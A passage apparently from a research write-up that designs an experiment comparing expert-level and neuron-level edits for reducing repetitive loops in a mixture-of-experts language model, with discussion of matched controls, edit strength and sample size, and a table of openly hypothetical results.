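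Edits matched to cause equal disturbance on neutral text may still cause unequal disturbance on the task, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. This matters for experts that run mainly during loops. Editing an expert that runs on 6% of neutral tokens and 60% of loop tokens will disturb loops about ten times as often as neutral text. That selectivity is an advantage, so a study should match edits on neutral text but also report their disturbance on list prompts.

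### Strength, side effects and random controls

A comparison at a single strength can favour either unit by accident, so a study should test several strengths. Raj tested a range of strengths for each steering vector and kept the most effective one whose estimated loss on three general benchmarks stayed within a limit. He then tested the chosen settings on new questions without adjusting them further. Of the settings chosen with a 1-point limit, 37.5% still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% of those chosen with a 3-point limit.

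Part of the difference may come from limited statistical precision. If an edit changes 5% of the answers to 1,500 questions, correcting as many as it makes wrong, accuracy stays the same but the lower confidence bound on the change is about one point below zero. A harmless edit could therefore fail the 1-point limit.

Random controls need to match the chosen units in layer, number and how often they run. The rearranged masks used by te Lintelo and colleagues matched layer and number. The measured effect can depend heavily on the choice of control. When Athmaram and colleagues promoted experts associated with religious words, such words became 3.7 times as likely as when they promoted experts that ran equally often, and 6.6 times as likely as when they promoted experts with outputs of similar length. On a second list of religious words, the ratios were 7.4 and 1.5.

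There may be few control experts that run about as often as the chosen experts. Gemma 4 26B-A4B routes each token to eight experts per layer, so at most 13 experts in a layer can run on 60% or more of the tokens. If two of those are the chosen experts, at most 11 remain as controls.

Random controls can also resemble the chosen edit. Luo and colleagues made some control vectors by randomly reversing the example pairs used to compute the real steering vector. A quarter of these controls had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that outperformed it all had similarities above 0.8. A study of neurons and experts should therefore report how many units each random set shares with the chosen one.

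### A worked design

Gemma 4 26B-A4B suits the test because it has a measurable failure and its experts are small. Its 3,840 routed experts contain about 2.7 million neurons in total. The test would compare four kinds of edit.

| Unit | Edit | Can another expert take its place in the same layer? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, before selection | Subtract a penalty from their router logits | Yes |
| Experts, after selection | Multiply their outputs by $1-s$ | No |
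| Neuron group from any routed experts | Multiply the activations by $1-s$ | No |
| One neuron | Multiply the activation by $1-s$ | No |

Setting $s$ to 1 zeroes a unit, and setting it to 2 reverses its sign, so the same operations would be available for neurons and experts. For the router penalties, the researchers would also count how often the router still selected a penalised expert, as Sharma and colleagues did.

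The researchers would rank all units on the same 24 looping outputs. They would then test 40 candidate edits of each kind on 64 development prompts with two seeds each, which gives 5,120 outputs per kind.

Before each test, the researchers would adjust the strength $s$ to give a $\kappa$ of 0.01 on neutral text. They would try $s = 2$ if zeroing a neuron group gave 0.0025, and $s = 0.5$ if zeroing a set of experts gave 0.04. If zeroing one neuron gave 0.000001, it would need $s = 100$, far outside its normal range, so they would instead test it at a fixed maximum strength and report that it could not reach the target.

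They would then fix the best edit of each kind and test it on new prompts at $\kappa$ values of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. The number of prompts matters more than the number of seeds. With $n$ outputs, $m$ outputs per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between outputs from the same prompt, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, 720 outputs from 360 prompts give about as much information as 655 independent outputs, while 720 outputs from six prompts give only about as much as 56. With 655 independent outputs, a standard test has about an 80% chance of distinguishing a loop rate of 7% from one of 3.5%.

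Suppose the results at a $\kappa$ of 0.01 were as follows. The figures are invented, except for the unedited rate, which matches the MoE model's 9 loops in 64 outputs on the reworded prompts in the Gemma study.

| Edit | Loop rate with chosen units | Loop rate with matched random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | – |
| Experts, before selection | 10% | 12% |
| Experts, after selection | 9% | 13% |
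| Neuron group | 5% | 12% |

The neuron group would beat the experts edited after selection by four percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 6.8. If both edits affected general benchmarks and the completeness of the lists similarly, this would be good evidence for neuron groups in this model at this level of disturbance. If the neuron group had reached 1% on the development prompts but 9% on new ones, the extra freedom to choose neurons would mainly have helped it fit the development prompts.

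The researchers should also report the two expert edits separately. If penalising experts before selection worked less well than scaling their outputs, the experts selected in their place might be producing the same loops. To measure the effect of routing changes in later layers, the researchers could repeat every edit with those layers' expert choices fixed, as Xu and colleagues did for single tokens. They would need to do this on recorded text, because a freely generated answer soon differs from the original. They should then repeat the whole test in a model with fewer, larger experts, such as Mixtral, where the result could differ.
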